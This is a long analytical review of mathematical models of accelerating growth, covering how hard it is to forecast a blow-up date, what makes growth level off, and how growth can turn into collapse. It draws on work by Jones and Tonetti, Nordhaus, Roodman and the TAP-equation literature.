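If each improvement is 10 percent, the 30 improvements take an average of 11.4 months when growth is accelerating and 18.6 months when it is steady. By the time the observer can tell the difference, two-thirds of the average time to blow-up has passed.

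Real observers would probably need longer, because the test makes several generous assumptions:

- The observer sees every improvement and the time it arrives.
- The observer knows the starting pace and how fast the pace would rise if growth were accelerating.
- Any acceleration begins with the first improvement on record.
- The observer decides only once. Checking after every improvement would raise the chance of a false alarm.

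Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that an observer who doesn't know the starting pace needs about 1.6 times as many improvements as one who does. With improvements of 10 percent each, that is about 45 improvements, which add up to a gain of more than 70-fold and leave about three months. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements is enough.

It is also unclear what to count. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Counting manuscripts gives a different pace from counting families, and neither count measures how much the results improve AI research.

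Even a correct finding of acceleration would not establish a blow-up date. In the second row of the table, the pace triples over 30 improvements. It could also triple by rising linearly with the number of improvements, which is A log A growth and has no blow-up date.

### Exponential growth before an explosion

Acceleration can also be invisible until just before the number of goods explodes, as in the variant of the TAP equation in which people mostly modify single goods. In Cortês and colleagues' example, modification adds 1 percent to the number of goods in each step, and one in a million combinations succeeds. Starting from two goods, growth is almost exactly exponential for about 200 steps, and they write that this phase gives "essentially no warning". At about step 210, with 17 goods, combination overtakes modification, and the number of goods explodes within about ten steps.

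There is little warning, and how much depends on the success rate. The table shows results from their equation for three success rates, with warning measured as the number of steps after growth first exceeds 1.1 percent.

| Success rate of combinations | Goods when combination overtakes modification | Steps until explosion | Steps of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 6 | about 110 | about 80 |
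| 1 in a million | 17 | about 220 | about 27 |
| 1 in a trillion | 38 | about 300 | about 13 |

The number of combinations roughly doubles with each additional good. Modification adds a good about every six steps when there are 17 goods, and about every two and a half steps when there are 38. When successful combinations are rarer, the economy is larger by the time they start to matter, and they then take over faster.

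Sorting new goods by origin would give an observer little more warning than watching the growth rate. In the one-in-a-million example, the equation has produced less than a fifth of one combined good by step 194, when growth has already risen above 1.1 percent. A real economy, where goods come in whole numbers, would probably have no combined goods yet.

The lack of warning also depends on the assumption that combinations of any size are equally likely to succeed. If only pairs can combine, combination's contribution to the growth rate doubles each time the number of goods doubles, rather than with every new good. In the continuous version, the growth rate then takes about 240 steps to rise from 1.1 percent to infinity, whatever the success rate. Observers would have much longer to notice, since the number of goods would double more than twice in that time even at the original 1 percent rate.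 Inventions that combine very many components are presumably rarer than those that combine two, so the case for a long warning seems stronger than the original example suggests.

### Forecasts from earlier dates

One can also judge a forecasting method by applying it to past data. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, repeat a test of this kind, which they credit to von Foerster and colleagues, for world population. They report that Charlemagne, with data up to the year 800, would have expected the singularity in 300 years, around 1100, and that Napoleon would have expected it in about 30 years.

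The figures of 300 years for Charlemagne and 30 for Napoleon make more sense as how far each would have missed the 2026 date, roughly, than as the time left before the singularity. On a hyperbola with ε = 1, the number of years left is one divided by the annual growth rate, so a singularity 300 years away implies growth of 0.33 percent a year, and one 30 years away implies 3.3 percent. Kremer's figures for population growth are much lower, at 0.06 percent in AD 1 and 0.6 percent in 1800.

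The same rule allows a simple test with the growth rates given earlier.

| Year of forecast | Population growth | Years left if ε = 1 | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 0.06% | 1,670 | about 1670 |
| 1800 | 0.6% | 170 | about 1970 |
| 1960 | 2% | 50 | about 2010 |
| 2020 | 1.05% | 95 | about 2115 |

Each forecast is later than the one before, and the last has moved by about a century in 60 years because population growth slowed.

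The margins of error reported with such forecasts show how precisely the data determine a curve's constants if the curve is right, but not whether it is right. Bellina and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population since the year 1000 and got a singularity in 2084, with a margin of 0.6 years. For world output since the year 700, they got 2048, with a margin of 0.4 years. Their population equation implies that the world should now be adding about 120 million people a year, but it added about 75 million a year between 2020 and 2023. They treat this as agreement, although the equation's figure is 60 percent too high.

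Bellina and colleagues think it is almost impossible to estimate a reliable date, partly because the estimate depends on where the data end. Their fits to two lists of milestones gave 2016, which had already passed, and 2058, with a margin of 18 years. When they calculated the events in the second list one at a time, the next milestones fell in about 2045 and 2065, with nothing special in 2058.

### Holding an economy at an unstable point

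In *The limits of control in the face of accelerating growth* (2021), the economist Abigail Devereaux argues that accelerating combinatorial growth makes an economy hard to steer as well as to forecast. In standard optimal control theory, the planner's target is a state to which the system tends to return, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl. With accelerating growth, Devereaux argues, the planner must instead keep the system close to a state that it tends to leave, like a marble on top of a ball. The period over which the planner can make useful predictions also shortens.

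The critical obsolescence rate in the TAP equation is such a state. The table assumes that one combination in a hundred succeeds. It shows the obsolescence rate that would keep the number of goods constant and how fast a small error grows.

| Goods | Obsolescence rate needed | Time for a small error to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 55 steps |
| 5 | 5.2% | 5 steps |
| 8 | 31% | less than one step |

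A planner can still control an unstable target by measuring and correcting errors faster than they grow, as cyclists do to stay upright. With two goods, a planner who checks every ten steps has plenty of time, but with eight goods, an error more than doubles in a single step. Devereaux's argument is therefore strongest where growth is fast and institutions are slow, and weaker if planners can speed up their own decisions.

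In *Creative evolution in economics* (2023), Devereaux, Koppl and Kauffman argue more broadly that people inside an economy that keeps creating new possibilities can neither identify the best set of choices nor predict the outcome of a choice. For instance, nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver, because they depend on who holds it and in what situation. The argument does not depend on how fast the economy grows, so if it is right, planners face these limits even under steady growth.

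Diamond's objection to fixed success rates also bears on the control argument. Diamond argues that bad enough institutions could reduce the success rate to zero. If so, governments have a way to stop growth that the TAP equation leaves out. Stopping invention altogether would be easier than keeping it at a chosen level, because a government would have to cut the success rate roughly in half for each additional good to hold the number of goods constant at a given obsolescence rate.

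Li and colleagues consider what happens if a company moves some of its automated researchers from improving AI to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share only postpones the blow-up. With λ = 1.40, moving half of them from the start delays it from about 17 months away to about 44. But if the share rises with the level of the software, to 47 percent at ten times the starting level and 85 percent at a thousand times, growth becomes exponential. If the share rises faster than that, growth is slower than exponential, so a planner who only wants to avoid a blow-up can err on the side of caution and does not need to find the exact share.

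The planner would still need to know r, which is 1.39 in this example. If r were 2, the shares would have to be 68 and 97 percent, and a company that followed the first rule would still head for a blow-up. Preventing a blow-up also does not by itself make AI safe. In another example by Li and colleagues, the ability to oversee AI falls ever further behind the AI's own ability, even though growth is only exponential and almost all researchers eventually work on oversight.

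### From limits on prediction to politics

Devereaux's 2021 paper draws political conclusions from these limits, applying its control argument to degrowth, the deliberate shrinking of an economy, and to the stability of states that combine central control with markets. The unstable balance in the TAP equation is relevant to plans to hold an economy at a fixed size, but the equation doesn't include institutions, so it cannot show which ones would cope best.

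An earlier essay, *Approaching the Singularity Behind the Veil of Incomputability* (Devereaux, 2019), responds to Roger Koppl's book *Expert Failure*, which suggests dismantling parts of the administrative state to strengthen democracy. Devereaux expects people to work around the state instead. As change speeds up, elections and legislation become too slow, and governments rely more on algorithms, so policy depends less on public opinion. Meanwhile, new technology makes it cheaper for people to solve problems without the government. Devereaux's examples include the sharing economy, cryptocurrencies and software-enforced contracts.

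Devereaux argues that to predict an economy, a computer must simulate it faster than the economy itself changes. More data do not necessarily help, because a large enough data set always contains patterns that arose by chance. He concludes that the state's size gives it no natural advantage in designing algorithms, and that private providers will find better solutions by trying many and dropping those that fail.

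That conclusion rests on claims about incentives in government and on the examples, not on a growth model. The limits on computation apply to entrepreneurs as much as to officials. Competition can make up for poor foresight when users can judge a product and stop using it, as with a payment app. It helps less when a mistake harms people who never chose the product, or when restraint works only if all competitors accept it. For example, a company that moved half its AI researchers away from improving its software could fall behind a rival that did not.

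## What makes accelerating growth level off

Accelerating growth can also slow without deliberate intervention. Economists and physicists have proposed several mechanisms, each of which changes a different part of the growth equation.

### Ceilings and S-curves

The simplest change is to add a ceiling K to the power-law equation:

dA/dt = kA^(1+ε)(1 − A/K).

The bracket is close to 1 while A is far below the ceiling and falls to zero as A approaches the ceiling, so growth stops there. With ε = 0 this is the logistic equation, whose solution is an S-shaped curve. The table uses ε = 1, a starting level of 1 and k = 0.02.

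| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 45 | 10 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| 49 | 50 | 42 | 4.5 |
| 50 | no value | 184 | 4.8 |
| 51 | no value | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| 60 | no value | 1,000 | 7.6 |

The curve with the higher ceiling stays within 10 percent of the hyperbola for 48.5 years, and by then it has reached only 3 percent of its ceiling. It rises almost all the way to the ceiling in the next two years. An observer in year 45 could not tell from the data that the ceiling existed.

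The growth rate in this equation peaks when the level reaches a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the ceiling, which is half at ε = 1 and a third at ε = 0.5. The growth rate of world population peaked in 1968, when there were about 3.5 billion people. At ε = 1, roughly the value von Foerster found, the ceiling would be 7 billion, which the world has already passed. At ε = 0.5 the ceiling would be a plausible 10.5 billion, but the equation would then give a growth rate of about 1.5 percent a year in 1800, when the actual rate was 0.6 percent. Neither version fits both the acceleration and the slowdown, so a fixed ceiling poorly explains why population growth slowed.

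Some writers have looked for an S-curve in the pace of change itself. Theodore Modis interpreted a list of 28 milestones this way, though all such lists have selection problems. LePoire's *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* uses discoveries in fundamental physics since the late sixteenth century. The discoveries within each topic follow a logistic curve, and so does the whole series. The early topics, Galileo's and Newton's gravitation and mechanics, developed most slowly, and relativity, quantum mechanics and nuclear physics developed fastest, in the early to middle twentieth century. In LePoire's account, discovery continues after the inflection point but change slows, which would leave more time to test new technology before people depend on it and would make fewer skills obsolete.

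An inflection in one field is weak evidence that total growth is slowing, because a new field can start its own S-curve as an old one flattens. The Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to produce a series of S-curves that add up to a dramatic but temporary speed-up, after which growth settles at a somewhat higher steady rate. It also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, with only one break in the United States in 130 years, around 1930. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 1 a year, its growth rate falls from 1 percent to half a percent in a century, even though productivity has no ceiling.

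### One slow task

Output can also slow because some part of production fails to keep up. Suppose that software accounts for 2 percent of the cost of everything an economy makes and all other work for 98 percent. Let output Y follow

1/Y = 0.02/S + 0.98/R,

where S is the amount of software, R is the amount of other work, and both start at 1. Output is then 1. Doubling the software raises it to 1.010, and ten times as much software raises it to 1.018. With unlimited free software, the first term vanishes and output is 1/0.98, or 1.020. The economy is 2 percent richer.

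The formula makes the two inputs complements, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0.5, the value in the example, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of an input cuts its relative use by half a percent. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links" and show that when tasks with a share s of total cost become free, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

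| Elasticity σ | Software free (2% of GDP) | Half of all labour free (33% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, making a third of the economy infinitely productive raises output by 19 percent. The gain looks very small partly because the formula holds the output of every other task fixed, so the people who used to do the automated work are left idle. If they and their equipment all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there, the gain would be 78 percent, which is large but still finite.

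Over time, complementarity reduces the weight of whatever improves fastest. An economy's productivity growth is roughly the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares of cost. When machines get cheaper but cannot easily replace other inputs, their share of cost falls, and so does their contribution to growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Jones and Tonetti estimate how the US economy has avoided this so far. Since 1950, machines in the private business sector have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people doing comparable tasks. Multiplying this gap by capital's average share of income, 35 percent, and adding a small negative term gives the sector's productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year. But capital kept its share only because machines took over more tasks, going from a third of all tasks in 1950 to about four-fifths. If no more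 tasks had been automated after 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth would have been lost.

The estimate of how many tasks machines perform came from asking ChatGPT, a method Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, the 3.6 points would shrink to 0.1. The forecasts depend on this estimate, but the argument that weak links slow growth does not.

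### Weak links and an explosion

Jones and Tonetti then let machines help produce ideas as well as goods, and simulate the future under two assumptions about how quickly machines improve.

If machines improve as they have in the business sector as a whole, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is about 6 percent by 2030 and nearly 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

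That explosion happens only if machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth ends up at half a percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the slower scenario, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not some tasks always require people, so nobody could tell from the growth figures which path the economy was on.

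In a middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. At the business sector's pace of improvement, growth then climbs very slowly towards 19 percent a year. That limit depends on population growing by 1 percent a year forever. In the formula, long-run growth is proportional to population growth, so it would fall to zero if population were constant.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only when machines have removed the vast majority of weak links, the steps that still depend on people. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) accepts this conclusion but distinguishes it from the claim that AI itself will advance slowly.

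Critics mostly dispute the speed of automation. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, apparently from a later version of their paper, but expects at least 30 percent by then. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, with σ = 0.3 and a stable capital share, income per person grows at about 1.43 times the rate at which machines take over the tasks that people still do. That rate has been 1.7 percent a year since 1950, which gives growth of about 2.4 percent before small corrections. For growth of 30 percent, machines would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year.

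This also explains much of the gap between an explosion around 2060 and the singularity within six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, whose model rules out weak links by setting σ to 1. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an account of the same research, they agree that bottlenecks are important and could make AI-driven growth trail off, but they show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this. They add that an economy only just past the threshold for an explosion may take many decades to reach one. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also finds that output can become infinite at a finite date when tasks are complements. Machines generate data, data make machines better at more tasks, and the growing stock of machines multiplies the effect. Either data or machines alone would give only finite growth.

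Complementarity may also slow recombination. *The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off* examines a problem that explaining growth by new combinations leaves out: a product with more parts has more ways to fail. If each part has a 99 percent chance of being sound and a single flaw ruins the product, a product with 10 parts works 90 percent of the time and one with 100 parts works 37 percent of the time. If a working product's value is proportional to its number of parts, its expected value peaks at about 100 parts, and adding more lowers it until the parts become more reliable.

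### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus proposes looking in ordinary economic statistics for signs of a coming explosion in growth. He divides the inputs to production into labour and "information capital", which improves quickly. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, growth per person and information capital's share of income both fall towards zero. If it is above 1, that share rises towards 100 percent and growth accelerates without limit. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and information capital that improves by 10 percent a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also grow explosively, although labour's share of income shrinks to almost nothing.

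Nordhaus's singularity has no date at which output becomes infinite, because capital improves at a fixed rate, as in a Type I explosion. To give the singularity a date, Nordhaus defines it as the time when the economy's growth rate passes 20 percent a year.

| Test | Result in the 2017 draft |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s |
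| Rising capital share of income | Positive: threshold reached about 2100 |
| Accelerating ratio of capital to output | Negative: slowly falling |
| Rising information share of capital | Positive: threshold more than 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity growth outside the technology industry | Negative |

The date of 2100 comes from extending the trend in capital's share of income in a straight line. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent when that share reaches 80 percent. The share was about 40 percent and had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, so it would need about 85 years to get there. A straight line is a weak guide because a real approach to a singularity would accelerate, and Nordhaus calls such projections primitive.

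Nordhaus also examined demand. If consumers shifted their spending towards goods whose prices were falling quickly, average growth would rise even without a change in production. Across 89 categories of US consumption since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which has slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

A revised article in 2021 still concluded that the singularity is not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) now updates the exercise every month with 12 indicators for the United States. On 1 July 2026 it found "no decisive evidence". It rated two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation: capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. It rated four as mild evidence and six as neutral, including growth in output and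 productivity.

An indicator can score as "strong" just by rising at its old pace, because the lab compares recent figures with a simulated range that assumes the trend stopped in 2010. Both top indicators scored this way. They fit the early stage of an explosion, but they were already rising before today's AI systems existed.

The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output, because the ratio could rise or fall. Machines might pile up before they raise output much, which would increase the ratio, but in a full explosion each machine would produce more and more, and the ratio would fall.

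Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, is more optimistic than its tracker's results suggest. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he saw a productivity revival under way, led by a small group of firms that use AI agents to finish whole workstreams in hours instead of weeks. These firms could be an early sign of acceleration, but they are still too few to produce one in the national figures.

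### Fewer people, fewer ideas

In models of idea production, a shrinking population can end growth even when no resource runs out and no task holds back the others. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) assumes that the growth rate of technology is proportional to N^λ/A^β, where N is population and A is the level of technology, and that N shrinks by a constant percentage each year. Birth rates make such a decline a serious possibility. A stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman, and in the figures Jones used, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

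When ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0) and λ is 1, the growth rate falls in proportion to the population. Suppose technology starts out growing 1 percent a year while the population shrinks 1 percent a year. All future growth then adds up to 1 on a logarithmic scale (1 percent divided by 1 percent), so income per person can never rise above about 2.72 times its present level. If ideas get harder to find, the limit is lower.

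| Year | Population | Income per person, β = 0 | Income per person, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 (1.00%) | 1.00 (1.00%) |
| 50 | 61% | 1.48 (0.61%) | 1.30 (0.28%) |
| 100 | 37% | 1.88 (0.37%) | 1.43 (0.13%) |
| 200 | 14% | 2.37 (0.14%) | 1.53 (0.04%) |
| Limit | 0% | 2.72 | 1.59 |

Jones estimates that if ideas get harder to find and the population declines, income will level off 60 to 90 percent above today's. With a constant population and β = 3, income would reach 1.59 times today's level after 100 years and keep rising, though ever more slowly. Growth ends in this model because the population declines, and even a small population would get richer without limit if it stayed the same size.

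In this model, income per person stagnates while the population and total output fall towards zero. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result. A society that raises its birth rate soon enough can return to steady growth, but if it waits too long, even the best policy may no longer restore it.

The result that a falling population slows growth depends on people being the source of ideas. If software can do research, the research workforce no longer shrinks with the population, and growth depends on the returns to research. As the population falls, the more likely limit on growth would then be the weak links, the tasks that still depend on people.

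### Rounding off a singularity

Johansen and Sornette interpret the slowdown in population growth as the rounding off of the singularity they predict for about 2052. The growth rate peaked in 1970, some 80 years before that date, but this gap is only about 4 percent of the two thousand years they studied. They attribute the early peak to "finite-size effects and friction" and conclude that humanity has already entered the transition to a new regime.

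Some rounding off is unavoidable before any singularity, but they give no rule for how early it may begin or how large it may be. Their smooth curve, which blows up in 2078, implies population growth of 1.8 percent in 1970 and 3.3 percent in 2020. Actual growth was 2.1 percent in 1970 and about 1.05 percent in 2020. If a growth rate one-third of the predicted one counts as rounding off, almost any slowdown could count too.

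As it stands, the claim cannot be proven wrong. The ceiling equation, one specific version of friction, does not fit the population record, but Johansen and Sornette can always appeal to some other friction. The predicted change of regime does not make the claim testable either, because a transition that began in 1970 and has no stated end need not produce any particular event around 2052.

The idea that friction rounds off a singularity in population growth could be tested in two ways. The first is to compare populations of different sizes, as physicists do with samples of a material, because a larger one should show a sharper transition by a predictable amount. There is only one world population, but the comparison might be possible with regions that were isolated in the past. The second is to measure the friction independently. Demographers have come close by tracing the slowdown to falling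 birth rates. Kremer's fuller model, in which richer people have fewer children, predicts such a slowdown without a singular date, so Johansen and Sornette's date adds nothing to the explanation.

### How far growth could run first

Growth may have a ceiling so high that it hardly matters for a long time. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that hyperbolic growth will probably stop being a good description sooner than exponential growth would, but not necessarily at a lower level.

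World output has grown by about 3.5 percent a year, and at that rate it would be about 30 times as large in a century. The historian Ian Morris, whom the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, doubts that the world has enough of the resources it now uses to produce that much. If the ceiling is 30 times today's output, exponential growth would reach it in about a century, and hyperbolic growth starting at the same rate, with ε = 1, would reach it in 28 years. If the ceiling is 1,000 times today's output, exponential growth could continue for another hundred years, but hyperbolic growth for less than one. A higher ceiling therefore allows much more hyperbolic growth but barely delays its end. A minimum generation time would lengthen the last part of the hyperbolic path.

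Nordhaus gives a reason to think some ceilings are very high. ENIAC, an early computer, used about 55 watts for each calculation per second. A desktop computer in 2017 used 75 watts for ten trillion calculations per second, so the energy per calculation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion. The argument is convincing for computing, where the product is information. It is much weaker for food, housing or transport, which need a minimum amount of material and energy however good the design, and these sectors would become the weak links.

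### Models that predict stagnation

Some of these models lead to stagnation whenever their assumptions hold, and others only leave room for it.

| Model | Long-run growth per person or of the level | Stagnation |
|---|---|---|
| Power-law equation with a fixed ceiling | Zero | Predicted |
| City with a scaling exponent below 1 | Zero | Predicted |
| Nordhaus, elasticity below 1 | Zero | Predicted |
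| Jones, shrinking population of inventors | Zero | Predicted |
| Ideas harder to find, fixed number of researchers | Falls towards zero, no upper limit on the level | Predicted |
| Jones and Tonetti, some tasks always human | 0.5% a year | Only if people stop improving |
| Jones and Tonetti, every task automated | Infinite at a finite date | Excluded |
| Johansen and Sornette, rounded singularity | Not specified | Allowed |

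In each of the first five rows, stagnation depends on an uncertain assumption. Nobody knows where a ceiling on technology would be, and estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital are too close to 1 to show whether it is above or below. Birth rates have risen and fallen before, and AI may make up for a shortage of researchers. Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario gives forecasters a different reason for caution, because growth speeds up for decades before the economy reaches the tasks that hold it back.

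## What turns accelerating growth into collapse

In the city model and the TAP equation, a system shrinks if it starts below a threshold, but growth moves it further above that threshold. Growth itself can cause a large, lasting fall only if it destroys something it depends on or makes the system more fragile. Some modellers include such mechanisms in their equations, while other writers have inferred a collapse from equations that contain none.

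### Growth that uses up its inputs

In work for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman simulated an economy with four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. The economy invests its output in increasing all four, and growth accelerates to infinity. In another version, Roodman adds natural resources as a fifth input, which production depletes and sunlight slowly replenishes. At first the stock of resources grows, which helps the economy and brings the take-off forward by a thousand years. The take-off then depletes the resources faster than they recover, and output plunges with them.

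This fall does follow from the equations, because production both needs the resource and uses it up. A simpler example shows how quickly it can happen. Let A be everything people have built up and R the share of a resource remaining, and let output be A²√R. Each year people invest 2 percent of output in A, and every unit added to A uses up 1/99 of the original resource. If the resource never ran down, A would follow the hyperbola with ε = 1 and become infinite in year 50.

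| Year | Resource left | Output | Output if the resource never ran down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 99% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 45 | 92% | 84 | 100 |
| 50 | 45% | 2,090 | no value |
| 50.5 | 19% | 2,870 | no value |
| 51 | 0% | 0 | no value |

Output rises almost 3,000-fold in 50 years and disappears within about six months of its peak. Five years before the peak, more than nine-tenths of the resource remains, so a survey of it would cause little alarm.

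If sunlight added a fixed amount of the resource each year, output would fall only to the level that this inflow could support. The simulation also fixes the amount of damage per unit of output, so the people in it can't switch to cleaner energy or use it to purify water. Roodman therefore treats the result as a sign that the economy is unstable, not as a forecast. The simulation also shows that an equation can reproduce the long acceleration of the past without output ever reaching infinity.

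Growth can overshoot without a singularity. The 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model, World3, in which population and industry grow exponentially on a planet with limited resources and a limited capacity to absorb pollution. Damage takes years to appear, so growth continues past what the planet can sustain, and then population and industrial output fall. In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to match recent data and again found overshoot and collapse, with most peaks slightly higher and a few years later than in the original model. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) found that the data fitted two of the model's scenarios about equally well, one ending in collapse and the other, with rapid technological progress, in a milder decline. Data from before a peak are poor evidence of what follows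 it, just as early data from the S-curves above did not show where the ceiling was.

### From counting goods to damaging the environment

Cortês and colleagues draw a much darker conclusion from the TAP equation. They reason that economic development causes most overexploitation of the planet, so an equation that describes development must also bear on the environment. Because the explosion comes without warning, they say humans might become extinct within decades if the equation correctly describes the climate. Wim Hordijk argues in *Technological Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (ProSocial World, 2025) that the theory implies that the Anthropocene, the period of large human effects on the Earth, is in some sense inevitable. Hordijk links the explosion of technologies to pollution, overpopulation and resource depletion, but also to better health care and living standards.

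The TAP equation has no variable for the environment. It counts kinds of goods, and estimating environmental damage from that count also requires knowing at least how many units of each good people make and how much harm each unit does. If a new model of electric car replaced a billion identical petrol cars, the count would rise by one while emissions fell. It would also rise by one if the new good were a more polluting engine. Forecasting human extinction would further require knowing how environmental damage reduces the population.

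*Exploring the conditions for sustainability with open-ended innovation* (Princepe, Quiñinao and colleagues, 2025) models part of the process that turns growth into collapse. Each technology in the model has its own labour needs, natural resource needs, environmental impact and effect on population growth. New technologies arrive with random values for these properties, and people adopt one only if it can work with the labour and resources available. As the environment deteriorates, technologies that rely heavily on it become harder to adopt.

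The outcome depends on a ratio, α, which is high when technologies need little labour and do little to increase the population. In the simulations shown, the behaviour changes at about α = 10 and again at about α = 15.

| α | Environment | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Completely depleted | Infinite at a finite date |
| 10 to 15 | Shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of innovations | Grows in proportion to the number of innovations |
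| Above 15 | Returns towards its original state | Levels off |

Above 15, technologies compete for a limited pool of free labour, and new ones that use fewer natural resources drive out older ones. Princepe and colleagues find that a different parameter, the average environmental impact of technologies, changes the results only gradually. They suggest that policies such as a universal basic income could help the environment by making people less dependent on labour-intensive activities. Their model has no wages, prices or governments, so it gives this suggestion only weak support.

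The environmental collapse follows from these equations, but a human collapse does not. In the worst case, the population becomes infinite on a planet with no natural resources left, because enough extra labour can make up for any loss of resources. Princepe and colleagues acknowledge leaving out resources that have no substitute. Adding one, such as fresh water, could turn the population explosion into a fall, as in Roodman's simulation.

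### Obsolescence that outruns innovation

Loss can also come from within innovation, when old ideas disappear faster than people replace them. Lee, Kempes and West (2022), in *Idea engines*, picture the ideas in use as a line. Firms, scientists or other agents occupy the ideas and try to move towards the newest. New ideas appear at the front of the line and the oldest drop off the back, so the number of live ideas, L, changes at the rate

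dL/dt = rIn − r_o.

Here n is the number of agents working on the newest idea, r is how often each tries to move forward, I is their innovativeness, and r_o is the rate at which the oldest ideas go obsolete. If new agents enter at the rate G and existing ones leave at the rate r_d, the line settles at a length of approximately

L = GIr/[r_o(r_o + r_d − 2r)].

For the values in their simulation (G = 4, r = 0.395, r_d = 0.4, I = 0.9), the formula gives the following lengths.

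| Obsolescence rate r_o | Live ideas |
|---|---|
| 0.39 or less | Grow without limit |
| 0.40 | 356 |
| 0.45 | 53 |
| 0.50 | 26 |
| 1.00 | 2.3 |
| 1.40 or more | About 1 |

Near the boundary of unlimited growth, a small rise in the obsolescence rate removes most of the ideas. When few new agents arrive or innovativeness is low, the stable range between unlimited growth and collapse almost vanishes, and the number of ideas can swing between abundance and scarcity.

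Collapse here means that only a few short-lived ideas remain; the equations do not include output or population. The runaway case has no blow-up date, because the number of agents grows exponentially at most and the number of ideas can't grow faster than the agents produce them. The collapse depends on treating the obsolescence rate, r_o, as a constant. If ideas go obsolete mainly because better ones replace them, obsolescence slows when innovation does, and collapse need not follow. A constant rate suits losses with outside causes, such as a change in the environment that wipes out species regardless of how many new ones evolve.

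Lee and colleagues found that the model's predicted distribution of agents resembles data on U.S. metal-stamping firms, Indian companies, coronavirus variants and scientific citations. All four seem to lie fairly close to the boundary of unlimited growth. The comparison supports the model's account of how agents spread out between old and new ideas, but none of the examples involves a collapse.

In a later study by Lee and Ortega-Díaz, described in Complexity Science Hub's *A 'Speed Limit' for Innovation* (2025), several routes can lead to the same innovation. More connections speed up discovery but shrink the range of conditions in which innovation lasts. In highly connected systems, almost every path leads to extinction.

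A different treatment of obsolescence produces no fall. In *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014), inventors can combine only inventions that are recent enough to be in use. Growth is hyperbolic while the stock is small. Eventually old inventions drop out of use as fast as new ones arrive, so the number available for combination stops rising and the total number of inventions grows by a constant amount each year. For example, if only the latest 1,000 inventions can form pairs, the number of pairs to try rises to 499,500 and stays there.

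### How a network loses most of its members

Growth can make a system fragile by making its members depend on one another. *Large extinctions in an evolutionary model* (Jain and Krishna, 2002) repeats the same steps to simulate a pond of 100 kinds of molecule, some of which help to produce others.

1. Each molecule has a 0.25 percent chance of helping to produce any given other one, which gives about 25 links in total at the start.
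2. The molecules multiply until each kind's share of the total population settles. Kinds that get too little help end up with a share of zero.
3. One of the kinds with the smallest share disappears, along with its links.
4. A new kind with random links takes its place.

In one run, little happened until round 2,854, when a new molecule, number 90, formed a loop with number 26, so each helped to produce the other. A loop like this sustains itself, and any molecule it helps can survive too. By round 3,880, it was supporting all 100 kinds of molecule, with 18 of them in a core of interlocking loops.

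The expansion also exposed the network's members to removal. Until the network covered the whole pond, the third step always removed an outsider with a share of zero. Once all 100 kinds belonged to the network, each removal had to take a member. By round 5,041 the core had lost many of its loops, and its growth rate was 1.24, compared with 1 for a single loop.

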